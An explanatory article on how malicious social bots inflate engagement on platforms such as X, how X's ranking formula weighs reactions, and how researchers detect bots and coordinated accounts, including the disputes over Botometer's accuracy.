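# How Malicious Social Bots Work: Mass Amplification, Fake Followers, Inflammatory Replies and Mutual Boosting

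## What a malicious social bot is and which signals it fakes

A social bot is a social media account that software controls wholly or partly. The software can publish posts, follow people, like, reply and repost, which means sharing another user's post with one's own followers. Many social bots do useful or trivial work. A malicious one deceives other users, most often by making a person, product or opinion look more popular than it is. Its operator is the person or organisation that controls it, usually along with many other accounts.

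Most of what researchers know about these accounts comes from Twitter, which became X in 2023. Twitter let outsiders collect data at scale, while Facebook's limits on access prevented most bot research there, as Gorwa and Guilbeault explained in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018).

### Bots, cyborgs, trolls and paid people

Definitions differ mainly over how much of an account's activity software must control. Ferrara (2022), in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, counted an account as a social bot when software controls it "predominantly or completely". Researchers call an account that mixes automation with a person's own activity a cyborg, and nobody has fixed the point at which a cyborg becomes a bot. Gorwa and Guilbeault found no agreement on whether "cyborg" covers a person who schedules posts with an ordinary publishing tool, or a broadcaster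 whose account posts headlines automatically while an editor checks it occasionally. The wording "wholly or partly" counts cyborgs as social bots, which avoids drawing a line that outsiders could not check, because they cannot see whether a person or software is controlling an account. They estimate it, often with a classifier that gives each account a bot score, usually between 0 and 1, and the estimates are sometimes wrong.

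A political troll is a person who posts under a false identity to provoke people or promote a political position. Journalists often call such people bots. The best-known case is the Internet Research Agency, a company near St Petersburg that reportedly employed hundreds of bloggers to write pro-Russian posts by hand under invented names. Gorwa and Guilbeault proposed the word "sockpuppet" for a false identity that a person runs by hand, and *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) likewise does not count trolls or human spammers as social bots, however malicious they are.

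A hijacked account is one that an outsider has taken from its owner, whether a person or a program then posts from it. One definition collected in *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017) covers software that controls "an adversary-owned or hijacked account". Under that definition, a stolen account becomes a social bot once a program runs it, but not if the thief posts by hand.

Clickworkers, people who like, share and comment for small payments, can replace bots entirely. Because they behave like humans, they evade filters built to catch automation. Real people's accounts can also be automated. During the 2017 British general election, some supporters let a program send political messages from their profiles, so the automated messages came from accounts with genuine owners and histories.

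### Why automation alone is not the problem

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists customer service, automatic notifications and humour among the uses of helpful bots. In *The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents*, Ng (2026) argues from simulations that purpose-built bots can also slow the spread of false information. The same code can be used to help or to harm, so rules against automation itself can block useful bots too. Twitter, for example, once removed ImpostorBuster, a bot built to expose antisemitic accounts. According to Gorwa and Guilbeault, Twitter's systems apparently took it down automatically after hostile users reported it, perhaps because it posted too fast.

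So the malice has to lie in deception and purpose, and the deception need not involve a false statement. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, distinguish distorted content from distortion of who is acting and how their actions came about, and then ask whether anyone disclosed it. One operator who uses 500 accounts to repost an accurate news story creates the false impression that 500 people cared about it. A parody account that announces itself as parody deceives nobody. Secrecy alone is weak evidence of malice, since people living under repressive governments have good reason to hide their names.

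### The signals a platform counts

Platforms publicly count an account's followers and a post's likes, reposts, replies, quotes and views. Together, these reactions to a post make up its engagement. A mention, which is another user's name written into a post, sends that user a notification. Trending lists show subjects that many accounts are suddenly posting about. An action by a script raises a count just as a person's does, unless the platform detects it and reverses the increase.

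Amplification is activity that raises these numbers without adding content. It can lead the platform's ranking software to show the post to more people, and people who see the numbers may take them as evidence that others agree.

### How engagement enters ranking

When a user opens the For You feed on X, software gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers, and puts them in order. X (2026) describes the central step in the documentation for its ranking code. A model built on Grok, the company's language model, estimates how likely this particular user is to like a given post, reply to it, repost it, block its author, report it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

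$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

X gives likes, replies and reposts positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports negative ones. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the 2023 version gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 1% chance of replying, the like contributes 0.05 to the post's score, the repost 0.02 and the reply 0.135. About two thirds of the total therefore comes from the reply, the least likely reaction. X's August 2026 weights cut the reply to 5.0, which would lower its contribution in this example to 0.05. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, in which Mick goes through each release with the help of an AI model, reports that the weight of a like had changed to 0.708 by late November.

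Because the score is a sum, one kind of reaction can make up for a lack of another. Li and Gao argue that this favours low-credibility sources, which are websites that fact-checkers and news organisations list as routinely publishing false or misleading stories. In their collection of posts about the 2024 US election, among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement on those linking to low-credibility sites and 46.4% on those linking to reliable ones. The rest was largely one-click reactions, which are also the easiest for a bot to produce.

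*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one person's AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, explains that X's ranking formula has no term for the likes a post already has. The formula's weights multiply a forecast about a single viewer, so a thousand fake likes do not add 500 points to a post. If fake engagement helps a post, it must do so by changing that forecast or which posts the software considers in the first place.

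Fake engagement could affect what X recommends in a few ways. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from a German media research institute, says the model has learned through training that posts with many likes, replies and reposts are potentially interesting to others. X also lists engagement counts among the data its software fetches for each candidate post, but doesn't explain there how it uses them. X's *For You Home Timeline Recommendations*, an undated help page that may describe an older system, names "posts liked by those in your network" as a signal. A bot could exploit that last signal only if real users follow it.

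Follow links also affect scoring elsewhere in the code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that the August release multiplied the score of a stranger's post by 0.75. When two users followed each other, it raised the reply weight on their original posts from 5 to 20. X had already announced in July that it would favour replies from people a user follows, as Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*. An operator therefore gains more from a real person who follows back than from another fake account. Bought followers could even reduce an account's reach, since the August code reserved a chance of extra exposure for little-seen posts by authors with fewer than 1,000 followers.

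Nobody outside X can say how large these effects are. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version of the code backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where it depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The August 2026 release is far larger, and in an interview quoted by Slashdot, X's Keith Coleman said outsiders can run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker. That should help, but outsiders still can't tell from the code how many extra views a batch of fake likes brings on a given day, and X keeps changing the code. In November it added labels for posts that fish for replies. These labels may remove the credit those posts get for predicted replies, but Mick could not confirm that the penalty was active.

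Facebook's system works similarly, though Meta describes it in more general terms. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (2026) says that several machine-learning models rank the feed together and that their inputs change often. For posts from accounts a user has not chosen to follow, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists signals such as how the user has engaged with similar content. The system then predicts which posts the user will find relevant and valuable, and ranks those higher. Here too, the ranking depends on a prediction about one person, and a public count can be at most one input.

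Predicting that users will react to a post is also different from predicting that they will approve of it. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a Stanford-led study that found X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest. This gives bot operators a reason to provoke anger.

### What people read into a count

The other way to profit from fake signals is to influence readers directly, without ranking software. For example, someone sees that a post has 8,000 likes and infers that many people found it convincing. CISA warns that the perception of influence online "can translate to actual influence". This is plausible, but the warning comes from a public information leaflet, not from experiments on whether fake counts sway people.

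Counts can mislead investigators as well. After the 2016 US election, researchers used Facebook's own advertising tools to estimate that people had seen posts from Russian-linked pages more than a hundred million times. According to Gorwa and Guilbeault, critics replied that automated accounts might have generated those views and that no one could tell how many came from actual Americans.

### From Massachusetts to the 2016 election

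Twitter opened in 2006 and encouraged outside developers to write programs that posted to it. By the early 2010s, computer scientists were finding large numbers of automated accounts there, many of them spreading spam and links to malicious software. Such accounts were soon used in politics too. During a 2010 special election in Massachusetts, a small network of them ran a smear campaign against one of the candidates, an early case of astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support or opposition. A year later in Russia, activists who were using Twitter to organise and to discuss an election found their hashtags clogged with automated posts meant to drown out the conversation.

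Gorwa and Guilbeault, who recount both episodes, also cite research on bots that interfered with political organising in Syria and Mexico. Studies reported substantial bot activity before the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election in 2016, and Congress called Facebook and Twitter to testify about foreign manipulation. Twitter announced in November 2017 that it had suspended more than 117,000 malicious applications in four months. Journalists covering the election used "Russian bots" and "Russian trolls" interchangeably, though confusion over what a bot is goes back to the 1990s.

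### Who operates them

Spammers and scammers use bots to push advertisements, collect personal data and promote worthless products. Sellers of engagement control many accounts and sell likes, reposts and follows from them, and they have little reason to care what the customer is promoting. Political campaigns and their supporters use bots to make a candidate look popular or an opponent look despised. States use bots, often alongside paid human writers, in influence operations, which are organised and usually covert attempts to shape public opinion. Gorwa and Guilbeault cite reports on government employees and proxies in China, Turkey, Syria and Ecuador, and these reports mostly concern propaganda aimed at those countries' own citizens.

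These groups do business with one another. A campaign that buys reposts from a seller never runs the accounts itself, so finding the operator does not always reveal who paid. Linking accounts to a government is even harder, because a careful operator can disguise where it connects from.

### One invented post

Suppose a low-credibility website publishes a made-up story that a city has hidden poison in its tap water, and an account calling itself a local news service posts the link. The account has 20,000 followers, nearly all of them fake followers, accounts that follow it only to inflate the number. Within minutes, a few dozen bots share the article, some of them mentioning a well-known journalist and the mayor in the hope that one will respond. Hundreds more repost it, several of them repeatedly, until a search for the city's water turns up little else. The bots also follow and like one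 another far more than independent users would, forming a mutual-boosting network that makes each account seem to have an audience. Other bots write furious replies under the post to start an argument. When the water company publishes its test results, dozens of accounts flood that post with abuse together, which researchers call a coordinated reply attack. A resident who looks up the story that evening finds thousands of reposts and an ongoing argument, and can't easily tell how much of it came from one operator.

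## How researchers identify bots and coordinated accounts

Researchers rely on indirect evidence to decide which accounts are bots. They train software to score accounts one at a time, or they search for groups of accounts that behave too much alike. Some buy followers or likes and record which accounts deliver them. Others study lists of accounts the platforms have removed. Each method misses accounts that another would catch, and any of them can flag innocent people.

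One cruder method, associated with Oxford researchers, treats 50 posts a day as a sign of automation, but it also flags enthusiastic people and misses bots that post less often. Another is to read through each account by hand, which works for a few hundred accounts but not for millions.

### Bot scores

The best-known bot classifier is Botometer. Its developers at Indiana University released it as BotOrNot in May 2014, and it handled over a million requests within two years, according to *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016). Much of the research on bot tactics depends on it, including Shao and colleagues' work on low-credibility articles.

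Early versions of Botometer fetched an account's data from Twitter and turned it into more than 1,000 numbers, called features. These included the account's age, how often it posted, how many followers its contacts typically had, and the emotional tone of its posts. The features went into a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree was a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. The software learned these questions from accounts already labelled as bots or people. The bot score was the share of trees that classified the account as a bot, so an account classified as a bot by 70 out of 100 trees scored 0.7. Most studies count an account as a bot if it scores above 0.5.

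*Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023), a later chapter by Botometer's developers, gives the accuracy of these versions as an AUC ("area under the curve") of 90% to 94%. An AUC of 94% means that when one bot and one person are drawn at random from the test accounts, the bot has the higher score 94% of the time. It does not mean that 94% of verdicts are right, because a verdict also depends on the score threshold for calling an account a bot.

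Many users misread the score as a probability, as if 70% of accounts scoring 0.7 were bots. The developers responded by displaying it on a scale from 0 to 5. Version 3 also added a "complete automation probability", which adjusts the score on the assumption that 15% of all accounts are bots.

Classifiers such as Botometer learn only from the example accounts they are given. By 2019, Botometer's public training collection held 57,155 accounts labelled as bots and 30,853 labelled as people. The largest group of "bots" was a set of spammy accounts from 2009 and 2010. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) point out that the researchers who collected these accounts called them "content polluters" and never claimed they were automated. Other accounts were labelled as bots because they had joined "follow trains", in which political activists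 follow one another to gain followers quickly.

Yang and colleagues tested how much the training examples matter by training a classifier on one collection of accounts and testing it on another, for many pairs of collections. In many pairs, the AUC fell sharply. Accuracy also drops for accounts that post in languages other than English or behave in ways absent from the training data. Version 4 of Botometer combines several specialised classifiers to reduce this problem, but people still have to label examples of each new kind of bot, which is expensive.

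Even a perfect bot classifier would miss a troll who types every post by hand. Because bot classifiers examine one account at a time, they can also miss a bot whose only unusual behavior is acting together with 200 others.

### What a flag is worth when bots are rare

Suppose a researcher collects 10,000 accounts, 6% of which are bots, and uses a classifier that correctly labels 90% of the bots and 90% of the people.

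| | Flagged as bot | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| People | 940 | 8,460 | 9,400 |
| Total | 1,480 | 8,520 | 10,000 |

It flags 540 bots and 940 people, so only 36% of its flags are correct:

$$P(\text{bot} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.06}{0.9 \times 0.06 + 0.1 \times 0.94} \approx 0.36$$

Incorrect flags outnumber correct ones because far more accounts belong to people than to bots. With the same classifier, 90% of the flags would be correct if half of the accounts were bots, but only about 8% would be correct if 1% were bots. A good result on a test set full of bots can therefore mislead a researcher who then applies the tool to ordinary users.

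False alarms also inflate the bot count. Reporting the share of flagged accounts as the share of bots would give 14.8%, about two and a half times the true figure. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more bots. If it caught 60% of the bots and wrongly flagged only 1% of the people, 79% of the flags would be correct, but 240 of the 600 bots would go undetected.

### The dispute over Botometer

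In 2020 Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer on five sets of accounts they knew to be bots or people. Botometer's developers had used some of these accounts to train it, which should have made the test easier. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser still concluded that its scores "are imprecise when it comes to estimating bots", and that most studies relying on it unknowingly count many people as bots and vice versa.

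Gallwitz and Kreil tested Botometer on accounts known to belong to real people. In April 2018, at the usual threshold, it labelled 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later the figure was 0.4%, possibly because the developers had added those members to the training data. In the 2019 tests, Botometer also flagged 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. It classified 60.7% of the automated accounts in Botwiki, a public collection of bots, as human.

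Gallwitz and Kreil then examined accounts flagged by the method used in published studies. Keller and Klinger had reported that the share of bots among the followers of seven German parties rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the procedure in May 2019, with the same unusually strict threshold of 0.76, Botometer flagged 51.8% of 521,991 followers. They checked every 2,500th flagged account by hand, 109 in total, and found no bots. More than a fifth of the 109 had posted only once, which was enough to give a new account a score close to the maximum.

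Their second sample came from a study of posts about vaccines by Dunn and colleagues, the only team that gave them its list. Botometer had flagged 197,971 of about 5.1 million accounts. Of the 121 that Gallwitz and Kreil examined, 116 showed no sign of automation and belonged to people or organisations, including a paediatrician in California and a public health officer in Kampala. At least two accounts were in the study only because the word "vaccinations" appeared in an appeal they had reposted for a blood donor for a sick dog. The other five used some automation, for example to post job openings, and none of them spread criticism of vaccines. Two other teams checked accounts that Botometer had flagged by hand. One found no bots among 29 accounts, and the other found one among 68.

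These checks are strong evidence that the published counts were far too high, but weaker evidence about how well Botometer recognises real bots. In the vaccine study it flagged only 3.8% of the 5.1 million accounts. If hardly any of those accounts were bots, even an error rate that low would produce a list made up almost entirely of people. Hand checks can also miss bots. A bot built to pass for a person may fool a careful reader, and another 11 accounts in the vaccine sample no longer existed, perhaps because Twitter had removed them. Gallwitz and Kreil also use "social bot" only for an automated account that poses as a human to manipulate opinion. They say they have yet to see one credible example, but a close look at 230 accounts cannot show that such bots are absent elsewhere.

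Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that researchers must already know the share of bots to measure it. A researcher who expects many bots can choose a low threshold and find them. With a threshold of 0.5, 67% of the German followers would have counted as bots instead of 51.8%. The automation probability also depends on an assumed bot share of 15%, which came from an earlier version of Botometer and was not checked manually.

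That is slightly too strong. A researcher who knows both error rates can correct the count. In the example above, the classifier flags 90% of the bots and 10% of the people, so if $p$ is the true share of bots, then

$$0.148 = 0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$$

and $p$ comes out at 6%. The difficulty is that error rates change from one group of users to the next. If the classifier wrongly flagged 14% of people instead of 10%, the same 14.8% would mean that only about 1% were bots. Hence nobody should trust a corrected count without a hand-labelled sample from the discussion under study.

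Botometer's developers now recommend such labelling themselves. In 2022 they defended the tool as accessible, popular and "extensively validated in the field", in a passage that *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* reproduces. They cited studies that had used Botometer, but this is weak evidence because using a tool does not test it unless somebody checks the results. The 2023 chapter acknowledges that the misreading of scores and the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar accounts are real problems, though it still treats Botometer as useful.

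Errors in bot detection can make a count of bots useless but still allow a useful comparison between bots and other accounts. For example, a study might find that accounts flagged by Botometer share a certain kind of article sooner than other accounts do. If Botometer's mistakes are random, they make that difference look smaller than it is. But if Botometer tends to mistake very active people for bots, the study may have found only that very active people share things early.

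### Coordination networks

One account that changes its name is nothing special, while 20 accounts that pass the same name around probably have something to do with one another. A coordination network captures this. It is a graph that links accounts whose behaviour is more alike than chance would explain. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method for building one, which needs no labelled examples of bots. They applied it, among other things, to 11,669 accounts that posted about the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation in Syria that disinformation campaigns had attacked. The steps were these:

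1. Choose a behavioural trace. The researcher starts with a guess about what an operator is doing. Pacheco and colleagues suspected that groups were boosting the same posts, so their trace was the list of posts that each account had reposted. Images, links, hashtags, posting times and account names can also serve.
2. Link accounts to the trace. This gives a network with accounts on one side, posts on the other, and a line for every repost. Accounts with fewer than ten reposts drop out, because they offer too little to compare.
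3. Weight the lines. Two accounts that repost a worldwide hit have little in common, so rarely reposted items count for more.
4. Compute the similarity of every pair of accounts.
5. Filter out the weak links. Here only the most similar 0.5% of the links survived.
6. Cluster. Accounts that are still connected, directly or through others, form a group, and a person then reads what the group posted.

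The third step uses a weighting called TF-IDF, which comes from text search. In its common form, the weight of post $k$ for account $u$ is

$$w_{uk} = n_{uk} \log\frac{N}{d_k}$$

where $n_{uk}$ is how often the account reposted it, $N$ is the number of accounts and $d_k$ is the number of accounts that reposted it. The fourth step treats each account's weights as a list of numbers and compares two lists by their cosine:

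$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{\sum_k w_{uk}\,w_{vk}}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_{uk}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_k w_{vk}^2}}$$

The result is 1 when two accounts divide their reposts in the same proportions and 0 when they have no post in common.

This example uses three accounts from a collection of 1,000. Half of the accounts in the collection reposted post 1, a viral joke, so it has a weight of 0.3 (using base-10 logarithms). Only ten accounts reposted each of the other three posts, so each of those has a weight of 2.

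| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 0.3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Account B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Account C | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Accounts A and B share two obscure posts and have a similarity score of 0.99. A and C share only the joke and score 0.02. Without the weighting, they would have scored 0.41, high enough to attract attention. B and C share no posts and score 0. After filtering, A and B form a cluster and C stands alone. In practice, two shared posts would be far too few to establish coordination, since A and B might just be friends.

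Among the White Helmets accounts, the method identified one group that reposted messages supporting the organisation and another that reposted attacks on it. Pacheco and colleagues also looked for shared images and found 315 accounts in three clusters that repeatedly posted the same ones during the 2019 Hong Kong protests, some supporting the protesters and some opposing them. When they searched for shared account names, they found six accounts that rotated seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and posed as fundraisers for both sides.

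In three of their five cases, Pacheco and colleagues could also check the bot scores of accounts in these clusters. Coordinated accounts were more likely than others to have high scores, but in two of the three cases most had low scores, so a search for bots alone would have missed them.

The method can also flag sincere campaigns, because it cannot tell them from deceptive ones. On one day before the 2018 US midterm elections, the largest cluster was 404 accounts that had posted the same sequences of hashtags. They had all used an app called Backfire Trump, which sent messages to the president after deaths from gun violence. The posts were automated and coordinated, but the accounts may well have belonged to people who wanted stricter gun laws and had agreed to let the app post for them. Share buttons on news sites cause a similar problem because they produce identical posts from readers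 who don't know one another.

The filter can also flag accounts that aren't coordinated, because every collection of accounts has a most similar 0.5%, even if they all acted independently. Pacheco and colleagues proposed, as future work, shuffling the reposts at random many times and keeping only links stronger than those in the shuffled data.

Operators can also hide coordinated reposting under thousands of irrelevant likes if the researcher adds all kinds of activity together. In *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025), Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues therefore keep each kind of activity in a separate layer before combining the evidence. Many earlier methods count two actions as simultaneous if they fall within a fixed period, such as six hours. Iannucci and colleagues instead give two matching actions less weight the further apart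 they are in time, and they add up the weights of repeated matches. Their model outperformed earlier ones on known campaigns, where the coordinated accounts were already labelled. Investigators of a new campaign have no such labels, so they cannot easily tell whether the model's settings suit it.

### Bought accounts and removed accounts

Buying followers gives researchers unusually clear evidence that accounts are for sale. If a researcher sets up an empty account, pays for followers and sees several hundred arrive, the seller almost certainly supplied them, though clickworkers rather than software may run some of them. Studies of fake followers rely heavily on this method, but it misses accounts that an operator keeps for private use and those of sellers the researcher never tried. Researchers also set up decoy accounts, or honeypots, and record who contacts them. The 2009–2010 spam accounts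 in Botometer's training data were collected this way.

Platforms have evidence that outsiders lack, such as the network addresses and devices from which users log in. In October 2018 Twitter opened a public archive of accounts that it had removed for taking part in influence operations. Such lists give researchers something close to confirmed examples, but each platform decides what to include. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 125 papers, compares the platforms' rules. Twitter's archive covered only manipulation that it could reliably attribute to a government or someone linked to one, so it left out ordinary sellers of likes. Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in July 2018 for groups that mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. It made fake accounts central to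 the definition in 2019 and added a separate category in 2021 for harm organised by mostly genuine users. Reddit has published only a few cases, and outsiders cannot tell whether it found more.

A removal list also contains only the operations that the platform caught, so a detection method that scores well on it may still be poor at finding more careful campaigns.

### Why control data matter

Similar behaviour among accounts is weak evidence of coordination unless researchers know how similarly ordinary users behave. Using Twitter's archive, Wang and colleagues reported "intentional, strategic interaction" among the influence operations of thirteen states, which suggested that governments were helping one another's covert campaigns. In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) tested this claim with control data, which the earlier study lacked. The data recorded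 the activity of ordinary users who discussed the same topics in the same period, and covered 26 campaigns from 16 countries.

Pantè and colleagues looked for states whose accounts reposted the same posts, used the same links or hashtags, wrote similar text, or reposted the same sources within ten seconds. They also measured how much accounts from one state replied to or reposted accounts from another. For that they gave each user a suspicion score with respect to the other country, the product of two fractions:

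$$\text{suspicion} = \frac{r}{t} \cdot \frac{r}{p}$$

Here $r$ is the number of the user's reposts of (or replies to) accounts from that country, $t$ is the user's total reposts (or replies), and $p$ is the number of original posts those accounts published. If the foreign accounts published 100 posts, a user who reposted them five times out of ten reposts in total scores 0.025, while a user who reposted them five times out of 1,000 scores 0.00025. The formula keeps very active users, who repost a little of everything, from appearing to coordinate with the foreign accounts.

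Pantè and colleagues ran 197 tests of whether the removed accounts had higher values than the control users, and none gave a significant result. Several pairs had looked suspicious in the country totals. The accounts from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates seemed to have a relationship with those from Qatar, as did Iran's with Cuba's. But for the Egyptian and Emirati accounts and the Qatari ones, the p-values were 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies. If there were no real difference from ordinary users, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time.

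This removes the earlier evidence for cooperation between states, but it does not rule out cooperation. The data include only 29 removed accounts from Qatar and 11 from Bangladesh, so the test could easily miss a modest amount of joint work. Pantè and colleagues also warn that choosing control users by hashtag may have made the comparison group too broad or too narrow for some campaigns.

### Access to data since 2023

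All of these methods except purchases and decoys need large amounts of data from the platforms. Twitter used to supply this data free through its API, an interface that lets outside programs request posts and profiles, but researchers could not influence what it provided. In 2019, for instance, Twitter stopped revealing whether a user had switched on location sharing, which had been an important feature for bot detection. Limits on requests also made it slow to collect data on who followed whom.

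Under Elon Musk's ownership, Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023. Yang and colleagues report that many research projects stopped or went on hold as a result, including studies of spam and social bots. Coordination networks are especially hard to map without this access, because the method compares thousands of accounts with one another and a small sample can miss most of the links. Researchers can still reanalyse old data, so much of what they know describes the bots and rules on Twitter before 2023.

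The main legal route to platform data in 2026 is the European Union's Digital Services Act. Article 40 is meant to give researchers access to public data from large platforms and, under stricter conditions, to internal data, which could show whether a platform's measures against bots work. Holnburger (2026) writes in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, an analysis from the German research organisation CeMAS, that the procedure is slow and tied to specific research projects, and that platforms often refuse requests. The procedure is therefore of little use for checking a current rumour.

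### Did drone strikes silence Russian bots?

Such a rumour spread in October 2026, after Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of Yandex, the Russian search and technology company, between 7 and 11 October. Within a day of the third strike, X users were claiming that accounts run from Russia had gone quiet. They said they saw the effect among supporters of Donald Trump, the German party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) and Reform UK. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, also said the strikes had reduced the number of pro-Kremlin bots, but many technology researchers disputed this, as Allnutt reported in *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence*.

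The main evidence for the claim was a genuine chart from Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company. It showed that on 11 October, automated requests from Yandex were down to 0.4% of their recent high. The chart counts bots in the sense of automated web traffic, not accounts on X or Facebook. Most of that traffic comes from Yandex's crawler, which visits websites to index them for the search engine and stops when Yandex goes offline. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* traces how the claim grew as people shared the chart. One version, with 674,000 views, added the Reform UK logo, though the chart contains no data about the party.

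Graphika, a company that maps online communities, compared activity before and after the strikes. In its AfD-related communities, 1,022 accounts published 40,365 posts on Sunday 11 October, 4% fewer than the 42,040 posts published by 1,037 accounts a week earlier. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. None of the communities named in the posts had lost its active accounts or heaviest posters. Graphika saw the clearest declines in Russian-speaking spaces.

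The check did not require identifying individual bots. The totals did not collapse, as they would have if Russian bots had made up a large part of these communities and then vanished. A few dozen bots among the thousand AfD accounts could still have gone silent without visibly changing the totals. The earlier Sundays showed how much the numbers normally vary, as Pantè and colleagues' control users did in their study.

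Other monitors looked at Russian networks more directly. The Ukrainian company LetsData found that Russia-linked bot networks had kept their usual weekly rhythm (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*). One of them had switched from imitating the German newspaper *Die Welt* to imitating the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform. A month later, however, the Ukrainian group CAT-UA found that pro-Kremlin messaging on three of the five topics it tracked fell on 8 and 11 October, when strikes halted Yandex data centres (Vivdych, 2026, *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?*). This brief, partial dip is compatible with Graphika's figures but much smaller than the posts on X had claimed, and it does not show whether bots or people had stopped sending the messages.

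In *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, DiResta (2026) notes that much of the apparent confirmation that Russian bots had gone silent came from users who felt social media had become more pleasant. Before 2023, an outside researcher could have tested that impression on Twitter cheaply and within days. In 2026, the quickest detailed answer came from a company with its own data.

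## Early sharing of low-credibility articles and mentions of popular users

A bot can promote an article by sharing it within seconds of its first appearance on a platform, or by mentioning a popular user in the post so that they might share it too. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2018) reported both tactics among Twitter accounts that spread low-credibility articles around the 2016 US presidential election. The review *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) still lists them as social bot techniques, citing older work.

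### The articles and the posts

Shao and colleagues used Botometer and Hoaxy, two tools from their own laboratory at Indiana University. Hoaxy collects Twitter posts that link to chosen websites. The researchers compiled a list of 120 low-credibility sources by merging lists from fact-checkers and news organisations. Between mid-May 2016 and the end of March 2017, Hoaxy collected 389,569 articles from these sources and 13,617,425 posts linking to them, including reposts. For comparison, it also collected 15,053 articles from fact-checking organisations and 1,133,674 posts linking to those.

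There were too many articles to check individually, so Shao and colleagues judged each one by its source. To test this method, they read two samples of 50 articles and could confirm fewer than 15% as accurate. The list of sources included satirical sites such as *The Onion* because some readers mistake satire for news. Leaving out *The Onion* did not change the result on early sharing.

Most articles went almost unnoticed, while a few spread very widely. A fabricated report linking Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman to occult rituals, published four days before the election, appeared in more than 30,000 posts. Shao and colleagues found that the more posts an article had, the larger the share that came from a few very active accounts. Some accounts posted the same article hundreds or thousands of times.

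### Six per cent of accounts, 31% of posts

To find out whether those active accounts were bots, Shao and colleagues first drew a random sample of 1,000 accounts that had shared at least one of the articles. Botometer could score 915 of them. An earlier version of the study, which Shao and colleagues released under the same title, gives the counts, with "likely bot" meaning a score above 0.5:

| | Accounts | Posts linking to low-credibility articles | Posts per account |
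|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bots | 54 | 3,587 | 66 |
| Other accounts | 861 | 8,069 | 9 |
| Total | 915 | 11,656 | 13 |

Likely bots made up 6% of the accounts and published 31% of the posts, about seven times as many per account as other accounts. They published only 4 of the sample's 598 posts that linked to a fact-check. Shao and colleagues then scored the accounts that had posted the most low-credibility links. Of the 961 that Botometer could score, 33% were likely bots.

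The random sample included only 54 likely bots, so a few extremely active accounts could have produced much of the difference. A more serious concern is that Botometer might mistake very active people for bots. Shao and colleagues checked for this in 11,190 other accounts and found almost no correlation (−0.007) between how much an account posted and its bot score.

That check does not rule out that an account might score high partly because of what it shares, since Botometer also analyses the language of posts. In Science Media Center's *Social Bots verbreiten zu viel Desinformation*, a collection of expert comments on the study, Christian Grimme of the University of Münster said he could not tell whether more bots were spreading disinformation or whether spreading it made more accounts look like bots. Grimme's group was already sceptical of the focus on bots and had previously criticised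 Botometer's developers.

People can produce this kind of concentration without software. In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) followed 664,391 registered US voters on Twitter from August to November 2020. Of these voters, 2,107 (0.3%) posted 80% of the group's links to fake news sites. Using Botometer and then checking accounts by hand, the researchers estimated that at most 7.1% of these heavy sharers were bots. The heavy sharers posted at the same times of day as other people and left similar gaps between posts. Three quarters of their posts were reposts, which they apparently made by hand, one after another.

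The 7.1% and 33% figures are compatible because they describe different groups. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues studied only accounts they could match to a voter record, and an account in the name of an invented person would rarely have a match. Their result shows that a very high posting rate is poor evidence of automation, but it doesn't measure how many of the heaviest spreaders on Twitter as a whole were bots.

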